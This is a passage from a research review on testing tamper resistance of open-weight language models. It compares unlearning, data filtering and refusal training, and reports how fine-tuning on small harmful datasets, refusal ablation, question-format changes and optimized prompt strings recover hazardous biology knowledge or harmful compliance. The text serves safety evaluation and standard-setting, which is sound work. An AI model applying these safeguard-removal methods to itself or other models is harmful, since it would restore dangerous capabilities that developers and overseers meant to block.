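What an attacker needs still depends on whether the knowledge was hidden in the model or missing from it. An attacker can bring back hidden knowledge with a little text on almost any subject. Teaching the model missing knowledge requires good enough material, and an attacker who already has that material may not need the model as much.

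The difference between recovering hazardous knowledge and learning it for the first time also affects whether the test is fair to the safeguard. Every model would fail a test that supplies unlimited teaching material, including one that never had the knowledge. Testers can separate the two effects by putting a model that never saw the hazardous material through the same fine-tuning. Its improvement shows how much the fine-tuning teaches, and any further improvement in the safeguarded model is recovery. Training this comparison model from scratch is expensive. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built could serve as the comparison, but only for models that are otherwise the same.

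### Fine-tuning on some facts and testing others

It is cheaper to separate the facts that the attacker trains on from the facts in the exam. Deeb and Roger (2024) developed this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

Deeb and Roger first define what it means to remove information from a model. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, the model had learned that date, and the developer had run the same unlearning process. If unlearning removes the information, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. They write this as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Zero means that no method could recover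 the founding year from the final weights.

Since nobody can calculate this for a real model, they estimate it with an experiment:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone to guess one another.
2. Run the unlearning method on all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions in their experiments.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

If unlearning had removed the facts, fine-tuning on the 628 questions would not help the model answer the other 157. If unlearning had only suppressed them, the fine-tuning might restore them all at once.

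Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. After fine-tuning, the models recovered at least 88% of their accuracy on facts they had learned in their original training. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on general questions fell to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of its knowledge of the dates.

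That 88% isn't comparable to RMU's 88% in the table above. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning, without subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36% by their measure. A standard should specify which of the two calculations it uses.

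They also checked that their test could detect hidden knowledge. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by training only half of its layers, so they knew roughly where it stored the information. They then ran unlearning on the other half. The model's accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget fell to 35%, although the information was almost certainly still in the layers that unlearning hadn't touched. Fine-tuning on some of those birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same kind of fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself taught very little about the other birthdays.

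Researchers often test unlearning by teaching a model new facts and then trying to remove them. Another birthday experiment by Deeb and Roger exposed a problem with this approach. For two of the three unlearning methods, they recovered less than 35% of the accuracy on newly taught facts, but the same methods failed on facts from the original training. A standard should therefore test knowledge from the model's original training, because new facts can make a weak method look good.

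Deeb and Roger describe two limits of the test. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the model might pass, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because a tester can split a list of dates into independent halves but can't do the same with the ability to write code. This makes it less useful for cybersecurity than for biology.

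Independent facts are also hard to find. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors. The model tested was older than the questions, so it couldn't have known anything about these people. Fine-tuning it on questions about some of the authors still significantly improved its score on the others. The questions must have contained patterns that helped the model pick the right option without knowing the answer.

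If WMDP questions share patterns, fine-tuning on some of them would raise any model's score on the rest, and testers would mistake better test-taking for recovered knowledge. Rosati and colleagues trained on WMDP questions, so their results could have this problem. Deeb and Roger's birthday comparison rules it out for the birthdays but not for WMDP. To rule it out for WMDP, testers would need to compare against a model that never learned the hazardous biology.

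### Restoring scores with unrelated data

If fine-tuning on data that contains nothing about the hazard restores a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge, the fine-tuning probably didn't teach it the answers. Qi and colleagues tried this with TAR, whose developers had used one collection of text for the model to forget and another for it to retain. Fine-tuning only on the second collection largely restored the model's WMDP biology score, both with the TAR developers' own code and with a separate implementation.

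They conclude that the safeguard had not removed the knowledge, since in their view a model that has lost information should not regain it from data that doesn't contain it. They found something similar with RepNoise, a safeguard meant to remove the information a model needs to answer harmful questions. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions.

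Even less data was enough to undo most of RMU's unlearning. In an experiment by Łucki and others, which Feng and colleagues describe, a model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions before RMU and 29.9% after it. Fine-tuning on five samples from the material the model was meant to keep raised the score to 62.4%, recovering about 95% of the lost accuracy.

Five samples can't teach much biology, so the more plausible explanation is that RMU left the knowledge in place but blocked access to it, and that almost any further training removed the block. Feng and colleagues' warning about hidden patterns still applies, because texts a model should keep can overlap with texts it should forget.

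Fine-tuning on unrelated data would be a sensible first test in a standard, because it takes few resources, is hard to dispute, and requires no hazardous material from attackers or testers. A safeguard that fails it should not count as removing knowledge. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, since an attacker can also fine-tune on relevant data.

Even a model that really lacks hazardous knowledge may be less durable than it seems. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that two models can hold exactly the same information about a subject and still change at different speeds when fine-tuned, because different sets of weights can give identical answers but respond differently to training. The researchers rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its answers and, using few resources,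 reproduced the tamper resistance that had seemed to come from filtering. They suggest that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once this effect is taken into account.

That weakens the case for filtering as a durable safeguard but doesn't eliminate it. The filtered models still had less knowledge of hazardous biology at release, which matters for anyone who uses a model without altering it. The new result concerns how quickly an attacker can teach them hazardous biology. Since an attacker can also rewrite weights, testing one particular version may overstate how long any model will resist attack.

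### Changing the format of the questions

Changing how testers ask the questions sometimes raises the score without any tampering. Qi and colleagues found this in the first TAR biology model that its developers released. It scored about 25% in the standard WMDP format, about what guessing would give. When they put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format, the model tended to answer in sentences, so they had a language model, and separately human readers, work out which option each answer had chosen. Both methods gave a score above 45%.

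Compared with the 70.5% that the TAR paper reports for the same model without the safeguard, that is a recovered share of at least 44%, before anyone had altered the weights. In the standard multiple-choice format, the safeguard seems to have interfered with the model's choice of answer letter more than with its knowledge of biology.

TAR's developers later released a second model. They had found that the texts meant to preserve the first model's knowledge included many about biology, and they removed these before training again. The second model's score did not jump in the chat format, but this model also gave garbled answers to harmless biology questions. Its answers to 100 such questions scored much lower than the first model's on an automatic measure of fluency. The fix therefore seems to have worked partly by damaging the model's ability to discuss biology at all.

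Feng and colleagues found that format also matters during the attack. They used one model that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned from ordinary documents. Both tended to recover with fewer examples when the fine-tuning data matched the format of the unlearning data. A tester who knows how a developer trained the safeguard could therefore get a different result from one who doesn't, even with the same amount of data.

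The exam format changed the testers' results for attacks that use only prompts. One such attack searches for a string of text that brings back unlearned answers when placed before each question. It restored nearly all of the original model's accuracy when the testers compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but it helped little when the model had to write out the text of the answer. The written result matters more if the attacker wants written instructions, as an attacker normally would.

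A prompt can also supply answers that the model doesn't know. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits of information, enough to encode correct answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions, which would take about 1,430 bits. To check whether this could happen, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then used the copy to search for a suitable string. The original model, without that training, scored 39.9% without the string and 53.8% with it. Testers who search for such prompts should therefore keep the test questions out of the search and try the finished prompt on a model that lacks the knowledge.

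A standard that uses WMDP should test each model before and after fine-tuning in at least two formats, the usual multiple choice and a written answer in the model's normal chat format. The higher score should count, because a model that can give the right answer in any format still has the knowledge. The undefended twin should be tested in the same formats, since otherwise a score change caused by the format could be mistaken for a change in the model.

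## Cases where the two tests give opposite verdicts

After tampering, a model may refuse harmful requests or answer them, and it may have the hazardous knowledge or lack it. The refusal test and the knowledge test give opposite verdicts on two of these four combinations.

| The tampered model | Refusal test | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| refuses and lacks the knowledge | pass | pass |
| refuses but has the knowledge | pass | fail |
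| answers but lacks the knowledge | fail | pass |
| answers and has the knowledge | fail | fail |

Real models fall somewhere between these cases, because compliance and knowledge both come in degrees.

### How dangerous the disputed cases are

A model that refuses dangerous requests but has the knowledge to answer them may become dangerous after one short training run. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, as Meta released it, complied with almost none of their dangerous biology requests. After fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, it complied with 73% of them. Its score on the WMDP biology questions was 73% before and after fine-tuning, so the training made the model more willing to answer but no more knowledgeable.

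A model that still has hazardous knowledge can pass a refusal test if the tester's attack is too weak. Booster, the defense that did well against a weakened attacker in *TamperBench*, doesn't try to remove knowledge. A tester who used only the weakened attack would pass the model, and a more determined attacker could then get it to answer. The model would probably have failed a knowledge test.

A model that answers harmful requests but lacks the knowledge to answer them correctly is usually less dangerous, because wrong advice is of little use to a criminal. *TamperBench* limits how much ability a model can lose, partly to exclude models that comply but lack competence. But a user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built could use it.

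Adding circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, made the filtered models do badly even when the prompt contained the answer. No defense O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text in the prompt. They note that someone who can search for such text doesn't need a model to find it, so the model may add little. It could still help a person who finds the text but can't understand it.

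Most models that refuse probably have the knowledge. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 requests for dangerous help in six scientific subjects, built around terms that regulators list as hazardous. It then asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same terms. The models answered yes for the large majority of requests they had handled safely. A model's own answer is weak evidence of what it knows, but the result is consistent with the high WMDP scores of models that refuse.

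### TAR did better with knowledge than with refusals

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect unlearning in some models and refusals in another, so their work is the closest thing to a direct comparison. The models with protected unlearning still scored near chance on WMDP after most of the original attacks. The refusal model also went through simulated attacks during training, but it was rewarded for still preferring refusals afterwards.

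The researchers fine-tuned the refusal version of TAR in five ways and then tried jailbreaks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the same Llama model with only ordinary refusal training. (These figures come from the paper's results table. Its text gives 61.7% for TAR.) Representation Rerouting, another defense built on the same model, did worse than ordinary refusal training, at 84.8%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, from 8.1 to 6.3.

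On the evidence available in 2024, TAR would have passed a standard based on WMDP and failed one based on refusals. Qi and colleagues described the improvement in refusals as marginal. They re-examined only a version that protected unlearning, and found it much weaker than the original tests had suggested. The original comparison may exaggerate how much harder refusals are to protect, because the refusal version got 100 rounds of training against simulated attacks and the knowledge versions got 750.

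### Models that lost knowledge and kept answering

Unlearning can bring a model's WMDP score close to guessing without making it refuse. Jiang and colleagues put their biology requests to Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU. A language model judge counted any direct compliance as a violation, even if the answer was only partly correct. The violation rate fell only from 93% to 87%, although an early version of RMU had cut the same model's WMDP biology score almost to guessing. A knowledge test would therefore show that most of the hazardous biology had gone, while a compliance test would show very little change.

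RMU had a larger effect on Mixtral, another open-weight model, whose violation rate in biology fell from 79% to 57%. But its rate across all six subjects fell only from 81% to 78%, and its rate in physics rose from 77% to 80%.

Unlearning can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR on two general lists of harmful requests, before any attack. On HEx-PHI, the original Llama model gave harmful answers to 4.3% of requests, compared with 29.9% for the first TAR model the developers released and 18.8% for its replacement. On Sorry-Bench, the rate rose from 22.2% to 58.3% for the first TAR model and 32.2% for the replacement. Both TAR models would still have passed a knowledge test in the usual WMDP format.

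Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have made the model forget some of its refusal training, as fine-tuning on harmless data can. Some of the harmful answers were probably poor, since both models also failed at school mathematics. Still, a developer who used TAR to reduce the risk of biological weapons would have released a model more willing to help with other crimes.

If a developer's safeguard weakens a model's refusals before release, a test that compares the model only with itself before and after tampering would miss that damage. A model whose compliance with harmful requests rises from 30% to 80% under attack seems to have lost less than one whose compliance rises from 4% to 80%. Testers should also compare the released model's refusals with those of the same model without the safeguard.

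### Multiplying the two scores

Dombrowski and colleagues combine both outcomes into one number, which they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The paper defines the safety gap as a model's score after someone removes its safeguards minus its score before. It measures the compliance rate on its own list of dangerous requests, with StrongREJECT as the judge. It scores WMDP in the standard way, so a tendency to refuse doesn't hide what the model knows.

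They measured this gap in two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on harmful or harmless examples, or by refusal ablation, which deletes from the weights an internal signal associated with refusing and needs no training. The table gives the biology results for fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples, calculated from the paper's accuracy and compliance rates. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Because of rounding, some gaps are 0.01 off the difference between the scores beside them.

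| Model | Score as released | Score after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
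| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap roughly doubled between the smallest and largest Llama models. As model size increased, accuracy on WMDP's hazardous-knowledge questions rose from 57% to 85%, and compliance after fine-tuning rose from 58% to 80%. The gap dipped at 70 billion parameters because that model already complied with 18% of the requests when Meta released it.

The small Qwen models show why the score after tampering is a better guide to danger than the gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests as released, so it had few refusals to lose, and its gap was only 0.03. Llama-3.1-8B refused almost everything until someone tampered with it. A rule that limited the gap would favor the Qwen model, even though both scored 0.53 after tampering.

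Testers should also take the highest score from several kinds of tampering. Refusal ablation raised Llama-3.3-70B's compliance to 99% and gave it a score of 0.81, compared with 0.64 after harmful fine-tuning. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples, many of which showed the model refusing harmful requests, raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from almost zero to 86%.

Whether the pattern extends to other models is unclear. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two families, and neither had special defenses against tampering.

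### What the product gets wrong

Multiplying a model's WMDP score by its compliance rate can make a model with little hazardous knowledge look dangerous. A model that scores 0.30 on WMDP, where guessing would give 0.25, and complies with 95% of requests gets a combined score of 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.285. An expert model that scores 0.85 and answers about a third of requests would get the same score.

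Subtracting the score expected from guessing separates them. Dividing by 0.75, the distance between guessing and a perfect score, then puts the result back on a scale from 0 to 1:

corrected score = compliance rate × (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

The ignorant model now scores about 0.06 and the expert about 0.27.

After RMU, Zephyr still complies with most harmful requests but has little of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. Multiplying its WMDP accuracy (29.3%) by its violation rate (87%) gives 0.25, but its corrected score is only 0.05. The original Zephyr has a product of 0.61 and a corrected score of 0.50. These scores are rough because the accuracy and violation rates come from separate experiments.

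The correction leaves a bigger problem. Because willingness and knowledge are multiplied, halving either one halves the score, but refusals are much easier to get around than missing knowledge. An attacker whose expert model refuses two requests out of three can ask again, reword the request or fine-tune the model a little more, whereas asking an ignorant model again just produces another guess. The expert model is therefore much more dangerous than its score of 0.27 suggests.

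Dombrowski and colleagues note that they measure willingness with dangerous questions and knowledge with harmless ones, so the product of the two scores overstates the danger if a model is worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

It would be better to report the compliance rate and the WMDP score separately than to multiply them. The product is most useful when the tester has already pushed compliance close to 100%, as refusal ablation did for every model of 7 billion parameters or more on which it worked. But then the product is almost the same as the WMDP score.

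### Which outcome suits which harm

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, or tendencies to behave a certain way. They suspect that filtering training data works for scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small share of the documents. Toxicity and willingness to comply with harmful requests don't depend on precise facts, so leaving out some documents may not prevent them.

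They present this as a hypothesis but have some evidence for it. Their own filtering held up under heavy fine-tuning on biology. They also tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and the filtering didn't consistently make those models more resistant to fine-tuning.

For biological and chemical weapons, the knowledge test should count for more. The knowledge is rare and technical, developers have some chance of keeping it out of a model, and a model without it can't help much even if it never refuses. Refusals are still worth measuring, because a model that doesn't refuse can help interpret material the user supplies, but losing them matters less if the model has little hazardous knowledge.

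For harassment and fraud, refusal is the main thing left to measure, because any model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one, and a developer couldn't remove that ability without ruining the model. The same is largely true of abusive imagery, since an image generator that can draw people already has most of the ability it needs. A developer could leave sexual images out of the training data, though, so a test of what the generator can draw might still be useful.

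Jiang and colleagues' results also suggest that removing knowledge of one subject does little to reduce other harms. After RMU, Zephyr's violation rate went from 98.0% to 97.8% in pharmacology and from 93.6% to 92.4% in psychology. Many of their requests didn't depend mainly on facts. A language model classified 37% of the requests as writing for harmful purposes and only 0.2% as looking up facts.

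Cybersecurity fits neither group well because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and a security professional may make the same requests as a criminal. A standard for cybersecurity probably needs a test of complete attacks, since neither testing factual knowledge nor counting refusals would separate dangerous models from useful ones.

### Requiring both tests

The strongest reason to require both tests is that each can catch failures the other misses. A knowledge test alone would have passed the biology version of TAR even as the model became more likely to help with other crimes. If the tester's attack is too weak, a refusal test alone can pass a model that has all the hazardous knowledge.

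Requiring both tests would discourage developers from improving one result at the expense of the other. Some researchers already report both. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) uses WMDP accuracy after retraining to check whether erased knowledge has come back, and a list of keywords to detect refusals. The keywords include "However" and "illegal," which can easily appear in a helpful answer, so the refusal count is the weaker of the two measures.

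A model may need to understand a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it. If so, removing the knowledge would make the refusal test harder to pass. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models without medical text, then taught them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones.

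The result depended on how the data was filtered. When only the medical words and phrases were replaced with a placeholder, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing more ordinary questions. When whole documents were removed, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. The filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so this method may not work if a developer wants a model to refuse only some questions on a filtered subject. They didn't report whether the refusals survived tampering. Their experiment shows that a developer can build in both properties before release, but an attacker might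 still remove the refusals.

The first objection to requiring both tests is the extra work. Testing a tampered model a second time adds little, but the two tests call for different attacks. A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals, while a serious attempt to restore hazardous knowledge may take a long training run on technical text. O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A tester who runs only the short attacks would learn little about whether the knowledge can return.

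A more serious objection to requiring models to pass both tests is that very few would. All 21 models in *TamperBench* lost much of their refusal behavior under at least one kind of tampering, so nearly every current open-weight model would fail the refusal test, and the knowledge test would rarely affect the verdict. A developer who had spent money on careful filtering would fail alongside one who had done nothing. Someone who thinks that no current open-weight model is safe to release might accept that result, but it would give developers no reason to filter.

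A standard can avoid this by requiring both measurements and basing the verdict on whichever one suits the type of harm. A model could then pass for biological weapons because it lacks the knowledge, and fail for harassment because its refusals are easy to remove. The developer would get credit for the filtering, and anyone deciding whether to use or release the model would still see that its refusals don't last.

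## Measuring how quickly a model relearns

A tampered model's score depends on when the tester stopped training it, and an attacker who has the weights can keep going. A more informative test scores the model repeatedly during the attack and plots the scores against effort, measured in training steps, tokens or examples. This effort curve shows whether a safeguard fails and after how much training.

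### From one score to a curve

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) gives the example of one model that collapses after 400 steps of hostile fine-tuning and another that collapses at step 50. Both get the same score after 500 steps, although the first was much harder to break.

Timing also favors the attacker. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer has to settle on a safeguard before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. They recommend a check from older research on attacks against AI systems, plotting the attack's success against its length to confirm that doubling the length doesn't increase success. According to that research, few realistic attackers could run 100 rounds but not 1,000.

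Many published tests stopped after very little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues list the longest fine-tuning attack in each of ten earlier papers that tried to elicit dual-use biology knowledge from language models. Four of the ten stopped at 20 steps or fewer, and the longest ran for 3,000 steps.

A curve can be reduced to a relearning time, the least effort at which the score reaches a level chosen in advance:

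relearning time = smallest e for which S(e) ≥ L

S(e) is the highest score that any of the tester's attacks reaches with effort e. L is the chosen level, often the undefended twin's score. Testers need to try several attacks, because a badly tuned attack makes the safeguard look slower to break than it is.

A model's score at release is a poor guide to how quickly it relearns. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained small models from scratch, again using medicine in place of a dangerous subject. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text or an answer, so a higher loss on medical questions means less medical ability. In their models with 521 million parameters, RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, raised this loss by 5.10 over an unprotected model, and a rival safeguard raised it by 4.79. RMU looked slightly better by this measure, but after RMU an attacker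 needed to train on only 0.16 million tokens of medical papers to match the unprotected model's loss on such papers, compared with 1.58 million for the rival.

It is also hard to compare how much two models regain if they start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) handles this by saving each model at every stage of unlearning, attacking all the saved versions, and comparing those that had almost the same accuracy before the attack.

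### Comparing with a model that was never taught

Relearning time also needs a baseline, such as the time the never-taught model described earlier takes to learn the same capability. If the safeguarded model takes just as long, the test provides no evidence that anything was left to recover.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that relearning speed can distinguish models that a test at release could hardly tell apart. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The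 researchers found the same pattern with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to be removed.

Harmless fine-tuning data gives a similar comparison. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) treats a model retrained without the forbidden material as the ideal. That model should not produce the material after harmless fine-tuning, but unlearned models tend to. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) varied both the amount and type of data, fine-tuning on 5 to 1,000 samples from hazardous texts, texts the model was meant to keep, and Wikipedia articles.

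Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the difference for biology. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and counted how many tokens of biology text each protected model needed to return to the unprotected model's loss. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and also leaving out the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment raised this to 92 million. The researchers' own method, which confines what the model learns about biology to one part of the network and then deletes that part, matched the broader filtering at 92 million. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed only 13 million, so it relearned the subject much faster than the models that had never been taught it.

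A safeguard can slow relearning more than leaving the subject out of the training data does. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, one group of models trained on data with the most strongly medical documents removed. A second group also had regular training steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers the models had to train on to reach the unprotected model's loss. The researchers applied RMU to models already trained on filtered data, so its results here are no lower than those for filtering alone.

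| Parameters | Filtering whole documents | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering single words and phrases | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model needed about 20 times as much medical text to relearn as the filtered model did. For this comparison, the researchers used weaker suppression and filtered out more words and phrases to keep the models' general ability comparable. The loss of ability in other subjects was fairly small, although the suppressed model got worse at biology questions.

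This makes relearning time harder to interpret as a measure of knowledge. A model that relearns a subject faster than a never-taught one almost certainly retained some knowledge of it, but a model that relearns equally slowly might either lack the knowledge or have it and resist training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* produced a model that knew the subject but relearned slowly by rewriting a knowledgeable model's weights. A tester who wants to know what knowledge remains therefore also needs the recovery tests described earlier, while one who only wants to know how much fine-tuning an attacker needs can use the relearning time directly.

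### TamperTest's single number

Dahlgren and Muhamed reduce a whole curve to one number, the tamper resistance integral. They score the model at release and after every 100 steps of a 500-step attack, and multiply two measures each time:

tamper resistance score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong. Capability is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The integral adds up this score over the attack:

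tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

T is the length of the attack. The published values all lie between 0.14 and 0.36, so they appear to be averages over the run, meaning the integral divided by T.

The number is higher the longer a model stays safe and useful at the same time. Suppose the two models that collapsed at steps 400 and 50 both keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.3 at the collapse. The first averages 0.40 over the 500 steps and the second 0.21, although they end in the same state. Because safety and capability are multiplied at each step, being safe early in the attack and capable later doesn't raise a model's score.

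Of the 11 models in the published ranking, Phi-3 Mini, an ordinary Microsoft model with no special defense against tampering, came first at 0.358. A Llama 3 model protected with TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it got about 8% of the WMDP questions right. That is far below guessing, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its average capability was 0.144. The product correctly penalizes that damage, but 0.145 alone doesn't show whether the model was dangerous or broken.

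Two different models can also get the same score. A model that only guesses on WMDP has a safety of 0.75, and if its capability is 0.45, it scores 0.34. A model with a safety of 0.45 and a capability of 0.75 also scores 0.34, but it answers 55% of the hazardous questions correctly, which is much worse for anyone worried about biological weapons.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model while disturbing its internal states, scored 0.321. The undefended comparison model scored 0.316, but it was a Llama 3.1, so the two weren't exactly matched. Changing how many examples the attack processed at a time moved one model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between those two scores. Dahlgren and Muhamed consider the rankings stable, which seems fair for the large gaps. The integral is a reasonable way to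 sort many models, but a standard should require the two curves behind it to be published.

### The filtered models in Deep Ignorance

The longest of these attacks on a knowledge safeguard ran for 10,000 steps, and O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models withstood it. It trained them on 305 million tokens, in two passes through 24,453 scientific papers on subjects close to biological weapons. The researchers ran it four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA.

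They gave two kinds of exam, both made from WMDP biology questions. One was multiple choice, without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model never saw the options side by side, and the testers checked which answer it considered most likely. The scores at release were:

| Model | Multiple choice | Options not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
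| Strictest filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Filter with a classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |

O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores during the attack but don't tabulate them. In the plots, the filtered models score below both alternatives throughout the fine-tuning. The alternatives were an unfiltered model with circuit breaking and another with both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. These had done slightly better than the filtered models on multiple choice at release, but their safeguards failed much sooner. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

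The result is strong evidence that filtering outlasts safeguards added later, but it has weaknesses as a measurement of relearning time. The unfiltered model scored only 8 to 12 points above the strictly filtered one, which left little room to detect partial recovery. The plotted curves average the four runs, whereas an attacker would keep the best one. The researchers say a different attack could probably get more capability out of their models.

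They tried to slow relearning further by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. This seemed to delay recovery slightly on multiple-choice questions, but it didn't help on the other exam and often raised the models' scores. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression worked much better, although they tested it only on medicine and on models less than a sixth of the size.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 10,000-step experiment on a larger model, so the evidence on scale comes from smaller ones. Rathi and Radford tested models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The effect was stronger for unlearning than for filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up than one trained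 with single words and phrases filtered out, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained with whole documents filtered out. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, the relearning time after filtering whole documents even falls in absolute terms as the models grow. If that trend continued, tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would overstate how well a much larger one resists relearning.

Relearning times also vary widely between papers. Filtered models caught up after 0.10 million tokens in one experiment and 85 million in another, and O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 305 million. The experiments used different models, subjects and attacks, and set different levels of performance for the attacker to reach. Glarou and Jaggi's attacker only had to match an unfiltered model at predicting the text of medical papers. A model can probably do much of that by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style,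 well before it can answer exam questions. A relearning time is therefore meaningful only for the test used to measure it, and a limit copied from one paper into a standard that uses another test would be arbitrary.

### Longer attacks on refusals

The same kind of curve works for refusals, with the harmfulness of the model's answers on the vertical axis. Zloczower and colleagues drew such curves for six defenses on four open-weight chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs for three passes (3,375 steps). They did this at three learning rates, which set the size of each update to the weights, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they scored answers to 1,000 harmful requests with StrongREJECT's small judge model and tested general ability with 600 questions.

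In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise was 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. Most defended models became harmful during the first pass through the data, at about the same point as their undefended counterparts, so their defenses hardly delayed the change.

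Harmfulness was higher in every run, but some of the rises were very small. A defense called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 at every point and every learning rate, though this model was much less capable to begin with, scoring 0.425 on the general test compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. On Qwen3-8B, VAA let harmfulness climb to 0.363 before it fell back to 0.241. General ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give, so the attacker ended up with a nearly useless model. CTRAP, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning wreck the model, was less successful on Zephyr, where harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

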